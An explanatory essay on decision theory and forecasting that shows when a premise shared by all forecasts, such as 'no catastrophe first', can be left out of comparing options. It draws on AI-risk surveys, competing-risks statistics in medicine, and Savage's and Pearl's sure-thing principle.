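# When a premise shared by all forecasts can be left out of a comparison of risks

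## What a shared premise is and what it means to set one aside

People who compare forecasts of risk often work under a shared premise, a condition they take for granted in every forecast they compare. Common examples are "if there is no nuclear war first" and "as long as humanity still exists". Setting a premise aside means leaving it, and the chance that it holds, out of the comparison. This sometimes saves a good deal of work without changing the answer, but in other comparisons it reverses the answer, even when the premise is worded the same way.

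A 40-year-old woman is choosing between two pension plans that cost the same. The first would pay her $1,500 a month for life from age 70, and the second would pay $1,400. She picks the first because it is better if she lives to 70, without asking how likely that is. She is right to leave that question out because her choice of plan doesn't affect how long she lives, and neither plan pays her heirs anything, so the choice makes no difference if she dies before 70.

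The same woman is also choosing between two jobs, and she compares the savings she would have at 70. She would have $300,000 if she took an office job and $400,000 if she became a commercial diver, so on the premise "if I live to 70", diving leaves her $100,000 better off. But suppose (the figures are invented) that 90 in 100 people like her reach 70 if they take the office job, and only 60 in 100 if they dive. She used the same premise to compare the pensions, but here it leaves out the main difference between her options, because a comparison of savings at 70 ignores the 40 in 100 divers who die before then.

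### Forecasts with and without a premise

An option is one of the actions or policies that somebody is comparing, such as a pension plan, a job, a law to regulate AI or the decision to pass no such law. A forecast is a probability or expected value for something that has not happened yet. A conditional forecast applies only to the cases in which the premise holds, while an unconditional forecast also counts the cases in which it fails.

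Conditional and unconditional forecasts often appear side by side in the debate about AI. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest round, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. The question included no premise about what governments or companies would do, so the answers are unconditional in that respect. According to a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70%, on the condition that there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

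The two figures also differ in the outcome and period they cover, but the difference in premise alone makes a direct comparison unsafe. Williams's 70% is not his overall estimate of the danger. To work that out, we would also need to know how likely he thinks it is that neither regulation nor a slowdown will arrive, and how much risk he thinks would remain if either did.

The law of total probability shows where the missing numbers go. Write X for the outcome, B for the premise, and P(X|B) for the probability of X given that B holds. Then

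P(X) = P(X|B)P(B) + P(X|not B)P(not B).

Each term on the right is the risk in one kind of future multiplied by the chance of that kind of future. Suppose someone accepts the 70% risk for a world with neither regulation nor a slowdown, gives that world a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 10% otherwise. (The last two figures are only for illustration.) Her unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, or 40%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but gives the unregulated world a 10% chance gets 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16, or 16%. They agree about how dangerous AI would be with and without restraint, and disagree only about the political question of how likely restraint is, but a reader couldn't tell this from the two unconditional forecasts alone.

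Expected values combine in the same way. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability, and a conditional expected value averages only the cases in which the premise holds. The conditional values here are $400,000 for diving and $300,000 for the office job. To get the unconditional values, count any savings the woman does not live to use as worth nothing to her. Diving then comes to $400,000 × 0.6 + $0 × 0.4 = $240,000, and the office job to $300,000 × 0.9 + $0 × 0.1 = $270,000. Diving is therefore worth $100,000 more than the office job under the premise, but $30,000 less without it. This calculation still overstates the value of diving, because the only harm it counts from an early death is the lost savings.

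### What the comparison is for

Whether we can safely leave out a premise depends partly on what the comparison is for. The woman with the two pension plans needed to know which plan was better, and her chance of reaching 70 was irrelevant to that ranking.

If she instead wants to know how much better the first plan is, she has to consider whether she will live to draw the income. The plans differ by $100 a month, but that difference is worth its full amount only to somebody who is certain to reach 70. At 40 she cannot be certain, and an income she may never draw is worth less to her than one she is sure to draw. The first plan is still better, but how much better depends on the probability that she reaches 70, which she had left out.

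She may also need to weigh the gap against a cost. Suppose she is already in the second plan, and the first charges a $5,000 joining fee, due today. She pays the fee whether or not she lives to 70, but gets the extra income only if she does. Her chance of living that long therefore affects whether she should switch, although she could properly ignore it when the plans cost the same. Many decisions about catastrophic risk are similar. A government that stockpiles vaccines or funds research into AI safety spends the money now, whatever happens later, but gets the benefit only if no other catastrophe happens first.

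The fourth use is to rank hazards by size, which people may do without any particular action in mind. A hazard is a distinct possible cause of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a large recent example. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk under the shared premise of "business as usual" over the next five years. They put the probability of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

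The experts then judged the same risks on the premise that society adopts pragmatic mitigations. Five kinds of risk stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. All 24 stayed above 5%. So the claim that experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from eighteen separate AI risks is true only under the premise of "business as usual". That premise is also awkward for a regulator to set aside, because the regulator partly decides whether business goes on as usual. Ranking hazards by size also doesn't settle which should take priority, because the largest may be one that no available measure would reduce by much, while a smaller one might be easy to prevent.

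### Why forecasters adopt shared premises

Careful people use premises that can mislead like this partly because forecasting without them is very hard. *forecasting the way i think about it*, an essay by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that nobody can imagine all the worlds in which a bad outcome, such as an AI catastrophe, might happen by 2100. A premise reduces the number of worlds to consider. Someone forecasting AI progress can then think about computing power and algorithms without first estimating the odds of a nuclear war, a pandemic and an economic collapse.

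Premises also let people with different views on other matters compare their models of the matter at hand. The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant discusses a typical example in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018). People ask one another for the date by which they think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) has a 50% chance of arriving, on the condition that civilization does not collapse for some other reason first. Garrabrant wrote the post to argue against this wording, but he thinks most people hear it as an instruction to imagine a world without the other catastrophes. He considers that version more useful to discuss, because it helps two people find the belief behind their disagreement and understand each other's picture of the future.

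One reader of the post comments that most people think about AGI and nuclear war separately. Without an instruction, some will ignore war because it does not come to mind and others will adjust their dates for it, so their answers will not be comparable. Another commenter doubts that anyone can keep the two subjects apart. Military conflict raises the risk of nuclear war and also gives governments a reason to build better computers, as it did with ENIAC, an early machine that the US military used for artillery tables and nuclear weapon simulations. This is a serious objection to treating the answer as a prediction. It is a weaker objection to using the question to find out where two people disagree, provided that both imagine the same thing when they set war aside.

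In a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and Kuusela (2026) divided the spread in experts' forecasts of AI's economic effects according to its source. Most of it appears to come from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. This suggests that experts who accepted the same premise about the pace of progress would still differ widely in their forecasts.

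Conditional predictions are also especially useful for warnings, because people who believe a forecast of catastrophe can act to prevent it, which makes the forecaster look wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions for this reason, and suggests that they might also clear up some of the confusion over why estimates of AI risk vary so widely. Williams's reported 70% is a conditional prediction. If governments do regulate AI and nothing terrible happens, his forecast will not have failed, because its condition will not have been met. However, the more often the condition fails, the fewer chances anyone has to check whether the forecaster was any good.

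These benefits depend on all the forecasts sharing the premise, and it is easy to lose track of which ones do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers two closely related questions. One group, instructed to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group, given no such instruction, estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. Portfolio reports that the two dates were 2042 and 2098 in the latest round.

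The researchers' allowance for wars and other disruptions may explain much of the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 round, or hardly any of it. The survey does not show which. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and they list the missing premise as one of several differences between the two groups' questions. The second group also answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the general one. Small changes in format moved the dates a long way elsewhere in the survey too. On the question about tasks, researchers who named a year for a given probability reached 50% after 17 years, while researchers who named a probability for a given year reached it after 34. Measuring the premise's effect would require asking two groups the same question and varying only the premise.

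Comparing risks under a shared premise raises two questions. The first is when the premise cancels, meaning that leaving it out cannot change which option ranks higher. It seems to cancel for the pension plans but not for the two jobs, though these two examples don't provide a general test. The second is what to do when the premise is survival. The woman choosing a job can at least look up how many divers reach 70, but someone comparing policies against human extinction has no such data. Comparing only the futures in which humanity survives would also leave out any effect the policies have on the chance of survival.

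## Stating the premise: three questions that sound alike

Before we can test whether a premise cancels, we need to know exactly what it means. People can understand the question "When do you expect AGI, assuming no catastrophe happens first?" in three ways, and the same person's answers can differ by decades depending on which one they have in mind.

In a conditional forecast, a forecaster takes all the futures she thinks possible, discards those in which a catastrophe comes before AGI, and gives a date for AGI based on the rest. In a hazard-removed forecast, she imagines a world in which the other catastrophes can't happen and gives a date for that world. In an unconditional forecast, she keeps every future in the count and treats AGI as arriving only where nothing stops it first.

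In *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, Garrabrant describes a forecaster, Alice, who thinks that AGI would arrive within the next 100 years if nothing else got in the way, with every date equally likely. She also thinks that without AGI, a nuclear war would wipe out humanity within the same 100 years, again with every date equally likely. The two dates are independent, but AGI and war are competing hazards because whichever comes first prevents the other.

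If war were impossible, her chance of AGI by year 50 would be 50%. The unconditional chance is 37.5%, which is the sum of two cases. There is a 25% chance that AGI is due in the first half of the century and war in the second, and then AGI arrives by year 50. There is another 25% chance that both are due in the first half, and AGI comes first in half of those cases, which adds 12.5%. Over the whole century, AGI comes before war in 50% of futures, and it arrives by year 50 in 37.5 ÷ 50 = 75% of those futures.

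The same reasoning works for any date. If t is the fraction of the century that has passed, the chance of AGI by then is

- t, with the hazard removed;
- t − t²/2, unconditionally;
- 1 − (1 − t)², on the condition that war does not come first.

| Alice's forecast | Chance of AGI by year 50 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 75% | 29.3 |
| Hazard-removed | 50% | 50 |
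| Unconditional | 37.5% | 100 |

Garrabrant gives 33 years as Alice's median conditional on no war first. That is actually the mean (33.3 years), and the median is 29.3, but the error doesn't affect his argument. The conditional date is early because war would almost always come before an AGI due in year 90 but almost never before one due in year 5. Excluding the futures where war comes first therefore removes mostly late AGI dates. Someone who heard 29, 50 and 100 from three people would assume they disagreed, although all three answers follow from Alice's beliefs.

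The gap is so wide because Alice is sure that war will come if AGI doesn't. If she instead gave war only a 10% chance over the century, spread evenly, her three medians would be 48.7, 50 and 51.3 years. A vague premise matters little when the hazard it mentions is unlikely, but a lot when the hazard is about as likely as the event being forecast.

### Imagining a hazard away

Garrabrant wants Alice to answer 50, and he gives a procedure that produces that answer. She picks a future at random from those she thinks possible. If it ends in nuclear war, say in year 40, she picks another from the futures in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe has happened before year 40. If that one ends in war in year 70, she picks again from the futures in which neither has happened before year 70. She continues until she picks a future that ends in AGI, and writes down the date. She repeats this many times,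 and her answer is the median of the dates.

An ordinary conditional forecast follows almost the same steps, except that after a war in year 40 Alice would start again from the beginning, so her next future could have AGI in year 5. In Garrabrant's version, she carries on from year 40 as if the war had not broken out.

A commenter on the post suggests reweighting the futures instead. For this to work, each future in which AGI comes before war must be weighted by the inverse of the chance of avoiding war until then. (The comment refers to the chance of war, which appears to be a slip.) For Alice, the chance of avoiding war until year 50 is one in two, so a future with AGI in that year counts double, and one with AGI in year 80 counts five times. The extra weight makes up for the late AGI dates that war cut off, and the median is year 50 again.

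Another commenter shows that a conditional forecast can give an earlier date as the outlook gets worse. Suppose you expect the first human to set foot on another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but there is a 50% chance of a disaster that would delay it (the numbers are invented). If the delay would be 10 years, your average date is 55 years away, and if it would be 40 years, your average is 70. Now make the disaster slightly worse, so that it counts as a catastrophe. A forecast "on the condition that there is no catastrophe" leaves out every future that contains it, so the date moves back to 50 years even though the outlook has worsened. An early date on such a premise is therefore not a sign of optimism, and two forecasters who draw the line between a setback and a catastrophe in different places will give different dates even if they expect the same things to happen.

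Hazard-removed forecasts avoid that jump, but several commenters raise another problem with them. Alice's two dates were independent by assumption, while real hazards often share causes. The commenter who linked military conflict to both nuclear war and better computers also traces a chain from climate change to drought and civil war in Syria, then to the involvement of Russia, Iran and the United States, and so to a higher risk of nuclear war. Alice's date for AGI therefore depends on how she imagines a world without nuclear war. If she removes only the warheads, states are still rivals and still have a reason to race for better AI. If she removes the rivalry, AGI may come later.

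### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers often meet competing hazards, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. *Weighing risks and benefits in the presence of competing risks* (2023) describes two main ways of handling this. Researchers can "censor" patients after a competing event, which means they stop counting them from then on, as they would if the patients had moved away. This amounts to assuming that somebody could have prevented the competing event. Alternatively, researchers can leave the competing events in and count how many people actually get the disease.

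The terms can mislead anyone who reads both literatures. Epidemiologists call the figure from censoring a conditional risk, but it answers the hazard-removed question, to which Alice said 50. It is not the risk among patients who happened to escape the competing event. What epidemiologists call unconditional risk is the same as an unconditional forecast.

The choice between the two can reverse a medical decision. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a drug would prevent 40 strokes among 1,000 elderly patients over ten years if none of them died of anything else, and that it causes 30 serious bleeds in the first month. With other deaths left out, the drug prevents more strokes than it causes bleeds. But if half of those 40 patients would die of something else before having a stroke, the drug prevents only 20 strokes and still causes 30 bleeds. *Weighing risks and benefits in the presence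 of competing risks* reports a reversal of this kind in a made-up dataset and recommends using unconditional risks for decisions.

Hazard-removed figures are still useful for some comparisons. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes censoring as "disallowing" competing events, and says that this helps researchers compare how fast a side effect occurs under two treatments without interference from other events. Garrabrant likes the hazard-removed question for much the same reason. Such a figure becomes misleading when people read it as the chance that something will happen. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* warns that the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate how many patients have had an event by a given time, overstates the probability when researchers censor competing events. *Competing risks and the clinical community* reviewed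 50 studies from leading medical journals, all in groups of patients prone to competing events, and found that the researchers often ignored the issue. One possible result is overtreatment, because a patient who is likely to die of something else gains less from having one hazard removed.

Even a researcher who wants the hazard-removed figure may be unable to get it from data. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines it as the risk we would have seen if we had "somehow eliminated competing events". The word "somehow" hides the difficulty Alice had with nuclear war. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients die of heart disease in one year, and 25 of the other 50 die of cancer in the next. The number who would have died of cancer if nobody had died of heart disease depends on how the two diseases are related. If they are independent, half of the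 heart patients would have died of cancer too, for a total of 50 cancer deaths. If the heart patients were all heavy smokers, perhaps all of them would have died of cancer, for a total of 75. If whatever weakened their hearts also protected them from cancer, the total stays at 25. The hospital's records would be the same in all three cases.

In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that this problem is general. For any record of who died when and of what, even a perfect one, there is a set of independent hazards that would have produced exactly that record. Researchers who assume independence can therefore always make their model fit, so a good fit is no evidence that they were right, although Tsiatis remarked that they often reported one with satisfaction.

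He also showed how large the error can be, using an invented example in which two causes of death are linked. With one set of figures, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 37% chance of reaching age 10 (the units are arbitrary). The usual calculation, which assumes the causes are independent, gives 14% even when done correctly.

Garrabrant's procedure has the same limit. Each time Alice picks a new future, she considers only futures in which neither AGI nor war has happened yet, which are also the only cases the usual medical calculation uses. The procedure gives the true hazard-removed date if AGI and war are independent, but its answer may be far from that date if they are not. This supports the commenter who doubted that the procedure would measure anything clear if the two hazards shared causes.

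*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which doctors can get round Tsiatis's result. In two common kinds of model, they can recover the link between the risks by using other measurements on each patient, such as age or blood pressure. But doctors have many patients to measure, while for AGI and nuclear war there is only one history, and neither event has ended it. A forecaster can therefore only state what she assumes about the link between them. No test of the assumption exists for ordinary medical data either, so Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* suggests asking whether the hazards share risk factors, as heart disease and cancer do and as divorce and the death of a spouse probably don't.

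### How AI forecasters state their premises

The premise in the AI Impacts surveys doesn't specify which of these questions respondents should answer. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) already included "without major negative disruption" in its question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task. Most respondents probably imagined a world without disruptions, as Garrabrant thinks people do, but a respondent who discarded the disrupted futures also followed the instruction. The words "major" and "negative" are open to interpretation too. A world war surely counts, but a ban on large AI training runs may not, since a respondent who fears AI might call it a positive disruption.

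Later questions in the same questionnaire assume instead that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. Researchers made this assumption when they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. We would have to multiply one of their answers by the chance that high-level machine intelligence ever exists to get the overall chance that it leads to that outcome.

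AI Impacts has changed its survey questions very little. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in that round were identical to those of 2022 and 2016, and Grace and colleagues mention the premise in the abstract of their paper on the 2023 results. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That round very likely kept the premise too. But Portfolio's article reporting the round's date of 2042 explained what high-level machine intelligence meant without mentioning the premise, so its readers would have taken 2042 for a forecast that allows for wars and other disruptions.

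How much this matters depends on how likely a disruption is. Suppose 2042 is a hazard-removed median, and there is an independent 10% chance that something halts research by then. The unconditional chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 is then between 45% (0.5 × 0.9) and 50%. That correction is small compared with the 56-year gap between 2042 and the same survey's date for the automation of every occupation.

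The premise makes a bigger difference in a forecast from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, demandingly defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%.

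If one person held both views, her unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Her unconditional median, the date by which that chance reaches 50%, would come when her conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That date is after 2050, but we can't tell from the published figures how long after. If she spread the second half of her conditional probability evenly between 2050 and 2100, her median would be around 2062. If she expected most of the remaining progress soon after 2050, it would be earlier.

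This arithmetic is exact for one person but only a rough guide for a panel. Three panelists might give AGI before 2100 a chance of 95%, 80% and 20%. If it arrives by then, they might put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 9.5%, 40% and 18%, and the median of those is 18%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

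The 80% also depends on panelists' judgment, because it is the chance that most of them will agree that AGI exists, and people can disagree about that even when they see the same machines. The same issue came up over an earlier LEAP question about the pace of AI progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute reworded its report after criticism. The report had presented 23% as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and now describes it as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to say that progress was rapid.

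### Putting a premise back

Forecasters sometimes estimate a risk across all possible futures when an analyst needs the risk in only some of them. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science would do more harm than good if it also helped terrorists to engineer viruses. To set the annual risk of engineered pandemics in his model's future "time of perils", he uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run risks and revised their estimates. Half were experts in a relevant field, and half were generalists with a strong forecasting record.

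The tournament's median expert gave a 1.22% chance that, by 2030, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The figure was 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. If these were one person's views, they would imply a risk of about 0.34% a year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.05% a year between 2050 and 2100.

The experts may think the world will become safer after 2050, but their later figure also leaves out the premise that humanity is still alive and still vulnerable. An engineered pandemic can kill 1% of humanity in 2080 only if there are still people in 2080. As Clancy points out, AI might also have transformed society by then and produced defences that end the threat of bioweapons. Futures in which humanity has died out or the threat has ended count in the forecasts as futures without a late pandemic, so they lower the later annual risk. An analyst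 who wants the risk in a world where people survive and remain vulnerable has to exclude them.

Suppose that half of all futures have dropped out in one of these ways by the later period, and that whatever removed them was independent of the pandemic risk. The annual risk in the remaining half is then about 0.1%, twice the original figure. That is still well below 0.34%, so the missing premise would explain only part of the fall. About six futures in seven would have to drop out to explain all of it. An expert who thinks that likely may believe that engineered pandemics will be as dangerous in 2080 as in 2040, even though her published forecasts seem to show the danger fading.

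The generalists' figures need less adjustment. Their median chances were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%, which come to about 0.06% a year before 2050 and 0.05% after. Clancy notes that the two groups disagree widely about extinction, so no single correction would suit both.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends that scientists give two numbers when a forecast of catastrophe may prompt people to prevent it: one for the danger if nobody responds and one that allows for the response they expect. The essay suggests that not having both numbers causes difficulty for climate scientists. They tend to be more cautious in their papers than in the popular media, perhaps because a public forecast that allowed for new policies might weaken the alarm that produces those policies.

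The essay attributes part of the disagreement about AI risk to unstated assumptions of this kind. Some people assume that companies will invest in safety and governments will regulate, while others assume that nobody will do much. The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls the habit of underestimating society's response "sleepwalk bias". Forecasts that assume no slowdown of AI at least make that assumption explicit.

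One reader replied that a single stable forecast usually exists even when the forecast affects the result. Suppose the true risk is 60% minus the published forecast, because a higher forecast leads to more precautions. A forecast of 50% would lower the risk to 10% and so be wrong, but a forecast of 30% would be correct. A correct forecast always exists if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, but there may be none if the risk changes in jumps. If a government acts on any forecast of 20% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 40% to 5%, then every possible forecast is wrong.

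Most real cases are smoother than this, but a stable forecast can still be accurate without being much help. The government that reads "30%" doesn't learn that the risk would be 60% if it ignored the forecast, which it needs to know when deciding whether to act.

The premise "if nobody responds" can be understood in more than one way. Suppose clear warning signs appear in half of all futures, and governments respond if and only if they see them. Without a response, the risk is 60% in futures with warning signs and 4% in the rest. The risk is therefore 4% in the futures where governments actually don't respond, because none of those have warning signs, but it would be 32% if governments didn't respond in any future. A forecaster who answered "what if nobody responds?" with 4% would be making a correct conditional forecast, but it would be useless as a warning.

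### Writing the premise down

Most of these confusions disappear if forecasters write out the question in full. The three readings of "no catastrophe first" need different sentences:

- Conditional: "Among the futures in which [hazard] does not happen before [event], the chance of [event] by [date] is __."
- Hazard-removed: "If [means] prevented [hazard], and [list] stayed as I now expect, the chance of [event] by [date] would be __."
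- Unconditional: "The chance that [event] happens by [date], and before [hazard], is __."

Each sentence also needs a definition of the hazard that separates it from a setback, and a note on whether the forecaster thinks the hazard and the event share causes. The conditional sentence should include the probability of its premise so that readers can work out the unconditional figure. The wording of the time limit also matters. "No nuclear war before AGI" and "no nuclear war before 2100" are equivalent for Alice, who thinks AGI would prevent the war, but not for someone who thinks a war could follow AGI.

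Alice's conditional entry would read: "Among futures in which no nuclear war kills everyone before AGI, the chance of AGI by year 50 is 75%. The chance that no such war comes before AGI is 50%. I treat the dates of the war and AGI as independent, except that whichever event happens first prevents the other."

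## Testing whether the premise cancels

With the premise in writing, we can test whether it cancels. Call the two options f and g and the premise B, and let p be the probability that B holds. V(f|B) and V(f|not B) are the conditional expected values of f when B holds and when it fails. The overall expected values are

- f: p × V(f|B) + (1 − p) × V(f|not B)
- g: p × V(g|B) + (1 − p) × V(g|not B)

Both lines use the same p, so they assume that choosing f or g makes no difference to the chance that B holds. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between the options:

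p × [V(f|B) − V(g|B)] + (1 − p) × [V(f|not B) − V(g|not B)].

If f and g are worth the same when B fails, the second bracket is zero and the true gap is p × [V(f|B) − V(g|B)], which is the gap under the premise multiplied by p. Unless p is zero, the ranking under the premise is therefore the true ranking.

The pension plans pass this test. They would also pass if each paid the woman's heirs $50,000 on her early death, because the two values only have to be equal. But suppose only the second plan paid her heirs, giving them $200,000 if she died before 70. If she reached 70, she would expect to draw a pension for 15 years, so the first plan's extra $100 a month would come to $18,000. With a 90% chance of reaching 70, that extra is worth $16,200 to her now, while the 10% chance of the death benefit is worth $20,000. The second plan is therefore better overall, although the first is still better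 on the premise "if I live to 70".

### The sure-thing principle

The ranking can stay the same even if the options don't match when the premise fails. As long as p is the same for both, an option that is better both when B holds and when B fails must be better overall, because both brackets in the formula are then positive. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle in 1954. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells the story Savage used to introduce it. A businessman thinking of buying a property considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. He concludes that he should buy, although he doesn't know who will win.

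Savage admitted that this reasoning seldom settles a decision, but he knew of no other rule outside logic that people accept so readily. (They don't always follow it. The best-known exception is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries.) He thought the version about what the businessman would do "if he knew" was too loose for a mathematical theory, so his formal axiom avoids the word "know". The axiom requires that if two acts have the same result whenever B fails, a person's preference between them should not depend on what that result is. In the pension case, her heirs could get nothing or $50,000, and as long as both plans pay them the same amount, she should choose the same plan whichever amount it is.

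When one option is better if B holds and the other is better if B fails, the ranking depends on p, the probability of B. If f is better by G when B holds and worse by L when B fails, then f is better overall if p is greater than L ÷ (G + L). With the death benefit, G is $18,000 and L is $200,000, so the first pension plan is better only if the woman's chance of reaching 70 is above 91.7%. She only needs to know whether her chance is above or below 91.7%, so a rough estimate may be enough.

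The cases also have to cover every possibility without overlapping. Pearl cites a proof of this by Robert Aumann and colleagues. The condition is easy to break when the cases are hazards. Suppose there are three equally likely futures: one with a war, one with a pandemic, and one with both. A policy saves 200 fewer lives than its rival in each of the first two and 300 more in the third. It saves 50 more on average given a war, and the same given a pandemic. But it saves 33 fewer on average across all three futures, because the future with both disasters was counted in both of the other averages.

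### Why the options must not change the premise

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a simple change to the example that makes the businessman's argument fail. In Jeffrey's version, which Pearl also retells, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. The businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys the property.

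Suppose owning the property is worth $50,000 to him whoever wins, and a Democratic mayor would cost him $500,000. Suppose also that the Democrat has a 40% chance of winning if he doesn't buy the property and a 60% chance if he does.

| | If the Democrat wins | If the Republican wins | Chance that the Democrat wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −$450,000 | $50,000 | 60% | −$250,000 |
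| Don't buy | −$500,000 | $0 | 40% | −$200,000 |

Buying is $50,000 better in each column but $50,000 worse overall. He should buy after the election, whoever wins, but not before it.

To allow for this act-dependence, let p be the chance of B under f, and q its chance under g. The gap between f and g is then

p × [V(f|B) − V(g|B)] + (1 − p) × [V(f|not B) − V(g|not B)] + (p − q) × [V(g|B) − V(g|not B)].

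The new third term is the change in the premise's probability multiplied by the amount that depends on the premise. For the businessman, the first two terms add up to $50,000 and the third is 0.2 × −$500,000 = −$100,000. The same formula explains why diving is $30,000 worse than the office job. Diving's advantage at 70 is worth $60,000 at a 60% chance, but diving also lowers the woman's chance of using $300,000 in savings by 30 percentage points, which costs her $90,000.

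### Causes and correlations

Jeffrey repaired the sure-thing principle by applying it only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that this excludes too much, because the principle still works when an act is correlated with a state but has no effect on it.

Medical records often contain such correlations, because patients choose their own treatments. Take 200 patients, half of them men, and suppose that men are more likely both to take a certain drug and to recover (the numbers are again invented):

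| | Men who recovered | Women who recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Did not take it | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall than those who didn't, but within each sex, those who took it recovered less often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Assume that the drug itself caused the lower recovery rates within each sex. A doctor could then expect 90 of the 200 patients to recover if all of them took it, and 110 if none did. Since the drug is bad for both men and women, it is bad for patients in general, as the sure-thing principle implies. We could not draw this conclusion under Jeffrey's rule, because sex and treatment are correlated in the records, where men made up 80% of the people who took the drug and 20% of those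 who didn't.

Pearl's version requires only that the choice of act should not cause a change in the probability of B:

P(B|do(f)) = P(B|do(g)).

The term do(f) means that someone carries out f, not that we learn f has happened. If B is "the patient is a man", both sides are 50%, because taking a pill doesn't change anyone's sex. The proof is that each act's expected value is a weighted average of its values in the two cases, so when the weights are the same for both acts, the act that is better in each case must have the higher average.

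An act can change the weights, as it does in a guessing game devised by the statistician Colin Blyth. The player picks a person at random either from those who took the drug or from those who didn't, and wins a dollar if that person recovered. In the table above, she should pick a drug-taker, who has a 60% chance of having recovered rather than 40%. But if she learned the person's sex before betting, she would prefer a non-taker in either case. This looks like a counterexample to Savage. Blyth told Pearl in 2015 that it worried Savage at first, but that he later denied it was one. It doesn't contradict the causal version, because the player's choice of group changes the chance that her person is a man from 20% to 80%.

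Records can suggest that a policy affects the risk of war when it doesn't, and they can also hide a real effect. Suppose that governments build fallout shelters mostly in tense years, and that shelters have no effect on the chance of war. War would be more common after shelter-building than after other years, but building shelters would not change the probability of "no nuclear war." Now suppose that weapons inspections cut the annual risk of war from 2% to 1%, and that governments agree to them only in tense years. If calm years without inspections also have a 1% risk, the records will show no connection between inspections and war, even though inspections prevent half the wars that would otherwise have begun in tense years.

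The same problem can affect expert forecasts. An expert asked "How likely is war if the government builds shelters?" may infer that a government building shelters must know something alarming, and give a higher figure. As with "what if nobody responds?", a correct conditional forecast isn't the number the government needs. A better question is how likely war would be if the government built shelters for reasons unrelated to the danger of war.

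Pearl takes a side in this dispute. He describes Jeffrey as refusing to admit the limits of probability theory, and he calls evidential decision theory, the approach Jeffrey founded, highly controversial. Its supporters would count a choice as evidence even about things the choice does not influence. Pearl's condition is more useful for most policy comparisons, because a government that builds shelters wants to know what the shelters will change.

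### Gains that come from moving the line

An option can raise the average value both in the cases where the premise holds and in the cases where it fails, without making anything better. Pearl explains this with a joke often attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that when the Okies moved from Oklahoma to California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages rise if the people who left were below Oklahoma's average but above California's. Doctors see the same effect when better tests reclassify mildly ill people from healthy to sick. Average survival rises in both groups, although nobody lives any longer.

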